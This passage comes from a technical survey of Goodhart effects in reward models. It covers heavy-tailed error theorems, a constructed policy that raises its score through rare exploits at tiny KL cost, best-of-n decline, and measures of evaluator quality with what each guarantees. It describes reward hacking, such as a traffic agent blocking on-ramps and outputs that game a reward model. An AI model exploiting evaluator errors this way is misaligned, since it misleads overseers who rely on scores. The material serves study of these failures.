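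*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a 2023 forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, turns this into two theorems, both for U independent of X. In the first, U has a finite mean and X is subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. The error must also have a clearly heavier tail than the true value, in the sense that for some p > 1

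tᵖ · Pr(U > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t grows

Under these conditions 𝔼[U | E ≥ t] tends to 𝔼[U] as t increases, so options selected for extremely high scores are on average no better than a random draw.

The second theorem applies to errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential, meaning that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) tends to zero. If U has a finite mean and no upper bound, then 𝔼[U | E > t] grows without bound, whatever the shape of U's distribution.

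A small example shows the difference in numbers. Let half of the options be worth 1 and half be worth 0, and let the error have a standard deviation of 1. An option with score e is either worth 1 with an error of e − 1, or worth 0 with an error of e. If p is the density of the error, the expected true value is

𝔼[U | E = e] = p(e − 1) / (p(e − 1) + p(e))

The table shows this for Gaussian error, Laplace error (whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero), and Student t error with three degrees of freedom (whose density falls like 1/x⁴).

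| Winning score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

A Gaussian error of 4 is 90 times as likely as one of 5, so a score of 5 is strong evidence of a good option. A Student t error of 4 is only 2.3 times as likely as one of 5, and an error of 99 is barely more likely than one of 100, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of a good option as it rises. Such scores aren't rare, since a score above 10 turns up about once in 4,000 draws with Student t errors. At a score of 2, though, the heavy-tailed evaluator is the best of the three, so a developer who checked only moderate scores would prefer it.

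El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the pattern in the flat column the weak law. They prove it for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error. Past a certain threshold, selecting harder no longer changes the expected true value, which stays at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1. They also show that when U and X both have power-law tails and U's is heavier, the highest scores are an excellent guide to true value, because nearly all of them come from high true values.

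For power-law errors, their rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller share than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. For ρ = 0.9, they conclude that one shouldn't select less than the top 49%. This is much too cautious even in their own setting. If the true value U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ = 0.9 and the error density falls like x⁻³·⁵, the expected true value is about 0.75 in the top 49% and peaks at about 0.90 near the top 10%. It then falls to about 0.72 in the top 0.4% and approaches 0.5 as selection tightens further. Power-law errors therefore do limit how selective one should be, but the correlation alone doesn't determine that limit, since Gaussian errors with the same correlation would impose none.

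*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the three cases to best-of-n. It proves that, for any bounded true value and independent error, the expected true value rises to the maximum as n grows if the errors are Gaussian, levels off below the maximum if they are Laplace, and returns to the base average if they are Student t, for any degrees of freedom.

In their simulations, the return began later when the errors had lighter tails. Student t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a clear downturn by n = 512 at every correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at n = 512, although by the theorem it must eventually fall. They also show why trials at small n can't settle how soon the return begins. If two evaluators differ only in the true values of their top-scoring fraction δ of options, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1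 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true values. A defect confined to the top 1 in 100,000 options can therefore change the result by no more than 0.1% of that range at n = 100, but it can dominate the result at n = 1,000,000.

### Unlimited score at almost no divergence

Developers use a KL penalty to try to limit how far a model can exploit the evaluator's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty fails to do this if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution. The proof explicitly constructs a policy (the rule by which a model picks its outputs) that exploits the errors despite the penalty.

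Choose a high threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Give the outputs that score above t a total probability of c/t, keeping their proportions to one another, and scale down the probabilities of all other outputs to make room. With probability c/t the model now gets a score above t, so its average score rises by roughly c or more. The cost is

KL ≈ (c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / Pr(E > t) ]

where Pr(E > t) is the base probability of such a score. For a heavy-tailed score, −ln Pr(E > t) grows more slowly than t. Dividing it by t therefore gives something that shrinks to zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with it.

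Suppose that Pr(E > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, which makes the base average 1.5. With t = 1 million and c = 100, one in 10,000 of the policy's outputs scores above a million. The average score rises by about 150, at a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. With t = 1 billion and c = 1,000, the average rises by about 1,500 and the divergence drops to about 0.00005 nats. So the average score can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. If the score were Gaussian, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise its average by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

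The average true value U hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the base model in all but one output in 10,000. If U lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when U is light-tailed, its average approaches the base model's average as the divergence approaches zero. This part of the argument holds even if X and U are not independent.

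The argument still applies when a language model picks its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because the score depends only on the finished text and any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities. For a heavy-tailed score, the exp(E/λ) formula for the ideal penalised model fails because the average of exp(E/λ), which the formula needs for rescaling, is infinite for every λ.

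The chi-squared divergence does reflect the change. It is about 10 billion in the case with t = 1 million, because some outputs have become 100 trillion times likelier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²), bounds the score even for some heavy-tailed rewards. A developer could also squash the scores into a fixed range without changing their order. This would protect training with a KL penalty but not best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

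The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, score and divergence would both grow, in which case true value might grow as well. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. A model can then get a higher score by making its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, so training puts little pressure on it to use the permitted divergence for better ordinary answers. They offer this as a toy argument and don't prove it.

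In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models were heavy-tailed. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly Gaussian for the small model and for Starling on the chatbot's text. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

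Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chatbot that using it in 1% of outputs would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot and raise the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the exploit in the theorem raises the score a lot with little divergence.

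This is mildly reassuring about two old models. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and it measured the tail of the score E, while the theorems about selection concern the tail of the error X, which nobody can measure without knowing U. A light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, because U and X would have to cancel at the extremes, but it doesn't rule one out.

Earlier, Gao and colleagues had found that the true reward eventually falls as a search optimises a small reward model. The theorems imply that this shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors aren't independent, since outputs that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike.

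### When the error depends on the true value

If the errors are independent of U, the selected options are never worse on average than the base distribution. For any fixed error x, an option passes the threshold t only if U ≥ t − x, and a minimum requirement on U can't lower its average. Since this is true for every x, it is true overall. The same reasoning covers best-of-n, where the threshold is the highest score among the other draws. With Gans's three outputs, selection does worse than the base distribution because the evaluator overrates the worst output and underrates the other two.

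Dependence on its own isn't enough to cause harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi let U and X be jointly Gaussian with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m they derive

𝔼[U | E > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

which is the earlier formula when c = 0. They assume a > b, in which case the multiplier is always positive and harder selection always helps. They also describe a positive covariance as harmful, because it lowers the multiplier. But it also spreads the scores out, which makes a given threshold easier to reach. With a = 2 and b = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.5 lowers the multiplier from 0.67 to 0.63, yet the winner of a best-of-1,000 search improves from about 3.7 to about 4.1.

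If b is larger than a, the multiplier can be negative, but only when a + c, the covariance of U with the score, is negative. Selecting for higher scores then lowers the expected value of U from the start. In the jointly Gaussian case, the expected value of U therefore never rises at first and then falls as selection gets stronger.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises. The examples in the last column come from the cases in this section.

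| Outcome | Correlation between score and true value among selected options | Average true value of selected options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | Power-law true value with a lighter-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum | Gaussian true value and error |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Bounded true value with Laplace or Student t error |
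| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | Error that is largest for the worst options |

Even in the benign case, with equal variances, the correlation between score and true value falls from 0.71 among all options to about 0.25 among the top thousandth. Within that group the score is a poor guide to which option is best, but the group as a whole is far better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for a negative correlation among the selected options, so some cases of power-law error that count as weak here would be strong under their definition.

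For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which U is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and the error tends to be large when U is small. Overall, the error has a power-law density falling like x⁻ᵇ, where b is now an exponent above 2. If the smallest possible error is 1, the expected true value at a high threshold m is about 1/mᵇ⁻¹. A larger b means a lighter tail, so the expected true value is lower when the error has a lighter tail. At m = 100, it is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4.

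This reversal comes from comparing equal thresholds. A score above 100 occurs about once in 10,000 draws for b = 3 and once in a million for b = 4, so the same threshold is a hundred times more selective for b = 4. In the top millionth of options, the expected true value is about one millionth in both cases. This search fails because large errors are linked to low true value, and a lighter tail neither helps nor hurts at a given level of selection.

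Gaussian errors can do similar damage if they are more variable for bad options than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers be Gaussian with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then fails, because the highest of many draws depends more on the spread than on the mean. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

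n = exp[ (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) ]

If the means differ by 1 and σ₁ = 1, this gives about 7 draws for σ₀ = 1.5 and about 3,000 for σ₀ = 1.25. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out how common right answers are. But it shows that the safe amount of search depends strongly on a difference in spread that would be hard to notice among typical scores.

An evaluator can fail this way even if it is unbiased at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues consider a Gaussian U with variance 1 and an error that is Gaussian with variance 4 when U lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score, and selection would help without limit. When the best options have no error, they lose the lucky boosts that ordinary options still get, so very high scores come almost entirely from options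 with U between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually tends to 1, because options near the top of that range need the least luck, but the example still shows that making an evaluator more accurate can put a low limit on gains that were unlimited.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which harder selection drives the expected true value, U, to minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of U, but its tail gets heavier as U gets worse. Checking the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

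When Thomas and Kwa first posted their theorems, some readers objected that assuming independence leaves out a more likely cause of disaster, extremal failures, in which unfamiliar conditions break or even reverse the link between score and goal. For example, smiling faces are a fair sign of happiness, but not once someone fills the world with artificial ones. Similarly, a human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but have no defence against one written to manipulate them. Such errors don't behave like independent noise. Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" for a result that leaves people where they started.

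Thomas and Kwa largely accepted the first objection. They agreed that failures in unfamiliar conditions are probably more important overall, but said they had wanted to show that selection can fail even without such failures. They defended the word "catastrophic" by comparison with "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for when a model completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that a developer has a serious problem if alignment training leaves a model no better than the untuned one.

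More recent data support the objectors, at least for some evaluators. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. Selecting the top-scoring program from 32 draws, rather than taking a single draw, lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points with the reward model InternLM2-7B. The drop was 16 or 17 points with Starling-7B, which is from the same family as the model whose scores had looked roughly Gaussian in 2024. Errors that are independent of correctness can't make the selected programs worse than the average of the base distribution, however heavy the errors' tails, so in these cases the errors must depend on whether the program is correct.

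## Measures of an evaluator's quality and what each one guarantees

To apply the theorems about error tails, a developer must know how the discrepancy behaves at extreme scores. Developers usually have only a sample of ordinary options, each with a score and either its true value or a human judgement standing in for it. They summarise this sample in one number, such as a correlation or an accuracy. The guarantee they get depends on both that number and the kind of search.

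### Correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that people adopt a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary conditions. They call a proxy good if its correlation r with the true objective is positive under the base distribution. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy gives a lower true value than the base distribution does.

A short derivation shows what r guarantees. Let Z_U and Z_E be the true value and the score, each measured in standard deviations from its average under π₀. Split the true value into a part that follows the score and a remainder W:

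Z_U = r·Z_E + W

Under π₀, W averages zero, has no correlation with the score, and has a variance of 1 − r². Now let a search change the distribution from π₀ to π, and let g be the resulting gain in average score. The average true value rises by r·g plus the average of W under π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average satisfies

|Σ π(y)W(y)| = |Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))·W(y)| ≤ √( Σ π₀(y)W(y)² · Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))²/π₀(y) )

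The first sum under the root is 1 − r², and the second is the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

true gain ≥ r·g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)

Laidlaw and colleagues split the score instead of the true value, which gives a slightly different bound:

true gain ≥ (1/r)·( g − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

In Gans's example, r is about 0.88. Always choosing output 3 raises the score by 1.25 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 49. For these values, the bound derived above allows true value to fall by up to 2.25 standard deviations, and the published bound allows it to fall by up to 2.39. It actually falls by 2.19, nearly as much as the bounds allow.

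The published version is better for showing that a search helps, because it guarantees an improvement whenever g exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²). Best-of-n on the three outputs meets this condition up to n = 18 and fails it from n = 19, where true value first drops below its starting level. The match is exact because, with three outputs, W can have only one shape, apart from its sign. With more outputs, a search can fail the condition and still increase true value. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both score and true value, yet no policy satisfies the condition.

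The required correlation rises quickly with the amount of search, because the score gain from best-of-n grows roughly like √(2 ln n) while √χ² grows like √(n/2). If scores are Gaussian, the condition holds for best-of-10 only if r is above 0.67. The threshold is 0.93 for best-of-100 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000, so even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that best-of-100 improves the true objective.

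The bound suggests maximising the score minus a penalty proportional to √χ², with a smaller penalty when the proxy is better correlated with the true objective. When an agent acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the distribution of situations the agent reaches and actions it takes. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step incurs only a small KL penalty, but its patients' blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

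Both penalties were tested in several simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewards average speed, and an agent trained without a penalty learns to block motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway move freely. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stands in for the true objective. The table gives median true reward, where higher is better.

| | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
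|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The chi-squared penalty did better in every row, although the two penalties are nearly tied for the chatbot. In the pandemic simulation, it recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement. These figures use the best penalty strength, which can be identified only with the true rewards. A developer who had to set the strength from an estimate of r might do worse.

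### Squared error and coverage

Researchers who study learned reward models more often start from the mean squared error under the base distribution,

ε² = 𝔼[(E(y) − U(y))²] for y drawn from π₀

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine it with a measure of coverage. For a comparison policy π\* that produces good answers, let

C = Σ π\*(y)²/π₀(y) = 1 + χ²(π\* ‖ π₀)

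C is small if the base model already produces the good answers fairly often. In Gans's example, the policy that always gives output 1 has C = 1/0.49, or about 2.

They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(C·ε²), however much computing it uses, because of the identification problem. An evaluator with a typical error of 0.001 over all draws can have an error of 0.1 on a set of options that turns up once in 10,000 draws, since 0.0001 × 0.1² = 0.001². If the comparison policy picks only from that set, C is 10,000 and √(C·ε²) is 0.1. An optimiser that can't tell whether the evaluator underrates those options can lose about 0.1.

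Best-of-n doesn't always get close to this limit. It makes no option more than n times as likely as before, so by the same inequality its average error is at most ε·√n. That limits the damage at small n, but small n also risks missing the good answers. Leaving out constants and assuming rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound the regret by

C·ln(1/ε)/n + ε·√n

As n grows, the first term falls and the second rises, so even the best n gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), and in some cases best-of-n can do no better. If we ignore constants, logarithms and coverage, ε = 0.001 gives a regret of about 0.01, ten times the 0.001 that a better method could reach.

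The better method penalises chi-squared divergence. It aims at the distribution

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (E(y) − λ)/β)

where β sets the caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The method draws n answers to estimate λ, then draws more answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to (E(y) − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. An answer's probability therefore rises only in proportion to its score, whereas a KL penalty lets it rise exponentially. Since β is separate from n, drawing more answers makes the method follow its target distribution more closely without making it any greedier.

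With β = 0.072, this rule never returns output 2, returns output 3 about 4% of the time, and reaches an average true value of 0.878, compared with peaks of 0.844 for best-of-n and 0.862 for the KL penalty. But β = 0.001 gives an average of only 0.69, which is worse than no selection. The theory recommends a β of about ε/√C, which is about 0.15 here. That value is safe but overcautious, with an average of 0.81, and a developer may know neither ε nor C.

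On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n with a public reward model rose and then fell as n grew, while their rule kept its gains. The rule's advantage is mostly in robustness. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat the rule in these experiments on either accuracy or the amount of computation.

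Squared error can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. In Gans's example, ε² is 0.047. Adding 0.19 to every score would lower it to 0.010 without changing any choice these methods make.

### Pairwise ranking error

Sriraman and Block object to squared error for two reasons. First, multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the squared error but doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects. Second, when people supply only comparisons between answers, there may be no true numerical value to compare the score with. They instead propose the pairwise ranking error, the probability that E and U order two random draws differently, where a tie under only one of them counts as half a disagreement.

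The evaluator in Gans's example gets a pair wrong only when exactly one of the two draws is output 3. That happens in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%, of pairs. Most developers would be very pleased with a reward model that ordered 96% of pairs correctly.

They also judge the search by a different standard, its win rate, meaning how often its answer beats a random draw from the base model, with ties counting half. For best-of-n they prove that the loss in win rate compared with π\* is at most about

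n·δ·ln(1/δ) + (the share of π\* that n draws can't reproduce)

where δ is the pairwise error. The second term measures how much of π\* lies on answers that it makes more than about n/ln(1/δ) times as likely as the base model does. The first term contains n·δ because best-of-n can make disagreements between E and U matter at most n times as much. For a suitable n, no method that works by drawing answers and reading their scores can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

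This is consistent with the result of Huang and colleagues, whose hard cases for best-of-n involve rare answers of very high value. A one-in-a-million answer and one in the top 1% both win almost every comparison, so a search that misses the exceptional answer loses little win rate. Which result matters depends on what people want from the search. For casual conversation, win rate may be all there is to measure. For medical advice, it would be a poor standard for the reason Whitfill and Slocum gave. If output 3 were harmful, with a value of −1,000 instead of 0.4, the pairwise error and every win rate would stay the same, but the average true value of best-of-4 would drop from 0.84 to about −77.

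A large n still gives poor results by either standard. On the three outputs, the win rate rises from 50% to a peak of 67% at n = 5, then drops below 50% by n = 21 and to 11% at n = 100. A 4% pairwise error is enough to allow this decline because n·δ reaches 1 at about n = 26, after which the bound no longer rules out anything.

As a remedy, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing n answers, keeping the top 1/M by score, and returning one of those at random. However large n is, no answer then becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, and the bound on the loss contains M·δ in place of n·δ, plus a term of order 1/n. With M = 2 and many draws, this method returns output 3 in 4% of cases and output 1 otherwise, for an average true value of 0.88 and a win rate of 73%. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse than this method on win rate. M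 still has to be chosen well, because in this example the method returns only output 3 once M is above 50.

### The ROC curve of a checker

In many tasks, each answer is either right or wrong, and a checker, such as a set of unit tests or another language model, scores it. A developer who accepts only answers scoring above some threshold accepts a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the strictest threshold, where the developer accepts nothing, to the most lenient, where the developer accepts everything.

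Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a given question, the ROC curve and the base model's accuracy a determine the accuracy of best-of-n completely. They also determine the accuracy of rejection sampling, which draws answers until one passes a threshold. By Bayes' rule, an accepted answer is right with probability

T·a / (T·a + F·(1 − a))

A larger n or a higher threshold confines the choice to the very highest scores, where T and F are both close to zero. Only their ratio matters there, which is the slope m of the curve at its strict end. If no right answers score above all wrong ones, both methods approach

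m·a / (m·a + 1 − a)

as search increases. If the base model is right 20% of the time and top scores are ten times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, accuracy can't get past 71% in the long run. To reach 96%, they would have to be a hundred times as common.

The area under the curve, its most popular summary, is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It determines the gain over a single draw at n = 2, which is a·(1 − a)·(2 × area − 1), but little about the gain at larger n. Suppose the base model is right 20% of the time. A strict checker that passes 60% of right answers and no wrong ones has an area of 0.8, and so does a lenient checker that passes every right answer and 40% of wrong ones.

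| n | Accuracy with strict checker | Accuracy with lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 36% |
| 10 | 75% | 38% |
| no limit | 100% | 38% |

The strict checker's mistakes only cause delay, because another draw will eventually produce a right answer that it accepts. The lenient checker accepts wrong answers along with right ones, and more draws don't help distinguish them.

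A developer can't find the limit of best-of-n accuracy by extrapolating from small searches. For any results up to some finite n, as long as the real limit is below perfect accuracy, Dorner and colleagues construct two checkers that fit the results as closely as desired. As n grows, accuracy approaches 100% with one checker and zero with the other. If the curve is assumed to be concave, meaning that a higher score is always at least as good a sign as a lower one, accuracy can't decline as n grows, but it could still approach 100%. This assumption fails at the highest scores in the case that Yano and colleagues studied, where wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones and m is zero. It also fails there in Gans's example. Since U in that example is the probability that an output is acceptable, we can treat acceptable outputs as right answers. The slope at the strict end is then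 0.23, and the formula gives the correct limit of 0.4.

Dorner and colleagues had small open models answer mathematics questions and other models grade the answers. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same with different graders up to n = 3, then diverged. On the full set, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with little search but differently with more. The formulas closely matched the results on single questions, partly because the ROC curves and the simulated searches used the same 1,000 answers per question.

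The ceiling also applies to training in an idealised case. If the reward is 1 for passing a threshold and 0 otherwise, the optimal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the rejection-sampling distribution as the penalty shrinks to zero. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also accounts for coverage, and derives how it and the ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best policy.

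*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed the ceiling earlier in programming. It used the ordinary unit tests of two coding benchmarks as the checker and much more thorough tests as the truth. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. For several of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so these models can't match that accuracy by resampling, however many attempts they make.

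If shipping a faulty program does four times as much harm as shipping a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models shown, even when computing is free. The risk grows with the number of attempts because a model solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Those models are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model, and newer models also run into limits when they grade their own answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the open model GPT-OSS-20B chose among its own programs with either of two existing methods, using more compute for the comparisons soon stopped improving accuracy. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, its selections remained much less accurate than a perfect selector's would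 have been with the same candidates.

### The variance of the score

The measures above all concern how well the score agrees with the true objective. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how fast a model can learn from the score. In policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model produces several outputs, and each training step makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If the model's current outputs all have nearly the same score, each step changes the model very little.

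They prove that the training time needed to achieve a given gain is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores under the initial model. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. Suppose an evaluator scored outputs 1, 2 and 3 in Gans's example at 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. It would rank them perfectly, so it would work with best-of-n. But its variance would be about 17,000 times smaller than that of Gans's evaluator, so the minimum training time would be about 26 times longer.

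Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also show that training can be fast with a reward model that orders almost every pair of outputs wrongly, if it scores one good output much higher than everything else. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't prevent slow training, because a reward model may give nearly equal scores to the outputs a language model usually produces and widely different scores only to outputs the language model almost never produces. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for one language model can be nearly useless for another.

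To test this, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the true objective. Five of the reward models were learned. They correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth was made by compressing the true scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did, since the true reward had a variance of only 0.26.

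After one pass, variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and accuracy on the model's own outputs correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not generalise. Longer training also favoured accuracy, because the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models and sometimes fell.

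High variance guarantees nothing about the true objective, since an evaluator that ranked every output in reverse order could also have high variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every language model also produced the largest increase in reward-model score. But it was inaccurate, and true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

### Whether benchmarks predict results after training

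Public benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. This is one minus the pairwise ranking error, measured on the benchmark's answers instead of on answers from the model in training. Recent results suggest that this accuracy only weakly predicts how training will turn out.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as reward models, which had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one of the trained models kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's average test score collapsed.

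*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the answers they lead to. For two older benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper's own benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can fit answers to individual users, reached 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These correlations are higher, but still too low to choose a reward model by its benchmark score.

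The best reward model can depend on when training stops. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), 4-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before giving a verdict supervised models of the same size, and a separate reference judge rated the results on a chess-style Elo scale. The model supervised by a judge specially trained for the task peaked at 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460, when the model supervised by the untrained judge was at 542. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the trained judge's model stayed ahead throughout. In another experiment in the same paper, the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed test pairs did not produce the best model.

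These results come from a few runs with fairly small models, and they don't show that accuracy is worthless. Accuracy would probably predict better if the benchmark used answers from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues found that training worked poorly, and tended to cause reward hacking, with reward models that had high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the trained model's own. Even a benchmark of the model's own answers would only cover those it gives at the start, and training changes which answers it produces.

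### Why none of these numbers permits unlimited search

The table lists the measures with their values for Gans's evaluator.

| Measure | Value | What it guarantees | For which search | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0.88 | A minimum true gain, given the score gain and χ² | Any search with a known, finite χ² | High r with a search that makes rare options common |
| Mean squared error ε², with coverage C | 0.047 | Regret of order √(C·ε²) | Selection with a well-chosen chi-squared penalty | A constant shift in the scores, which raises ε² but changes no choice |
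| Pairwise ranking error | 0.039 | A win rate near the best achievable | Best-of-n with a well-chosen n, or sampling from the top 1/M | Rare answers that do great harm |
| Slope of the ROC curve at the strict end | 0.23 | The accuracy that unlimited search approaches | Best-of-n and rejection sampling | Small samples, which can't reveal it |
| Variance of the score | 0.005 | Nothing about true value, but a low variance means slow training | Policy-gradient training | Widely spread scores that are wrong |

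Correlation, squared error and pairwise error are all averages over the base distribution, so, like average error, they can look good even when the evaluator is wrong about rare options. If output 3 turned up once in a million draws and outputs 1 and 2 were equally likely otherwise, the correlation between E and U would be above 0.99999 and the evaluator would misorder only two pairs in a million. An unlimited search would still always return output 3.

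The same construction works for any standard short of perfection. Let true values and scores lie between 0 and 1, and let the highest-scoring options have a total base probability of p. Whether these options are all excellent or all worthless changes the mean squared error by at most p and the pairwise error by at most 2p. But once n is much larger than 1/p, best-of-n almost always returns one of them. This is why the bounds contain χ², C or n as well as the error.

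This argument doesn't apply to the slope of the ROC curve, because the slope describes only the very highest scores. But the slope is a limit, so no finite sample can determine it. A developer can instead draw a million answers, score them all, and find the true values of the top hundred. This directly measures quality in the top 1 in 10,000, which is roughly where the answers chosen by best-of-10,000 fall. It guarantees nothing about a search a thousand times larger, or about one that builds options the base model would never produce, for which χ² is infinite.

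## Evaluators that leave out something that matters

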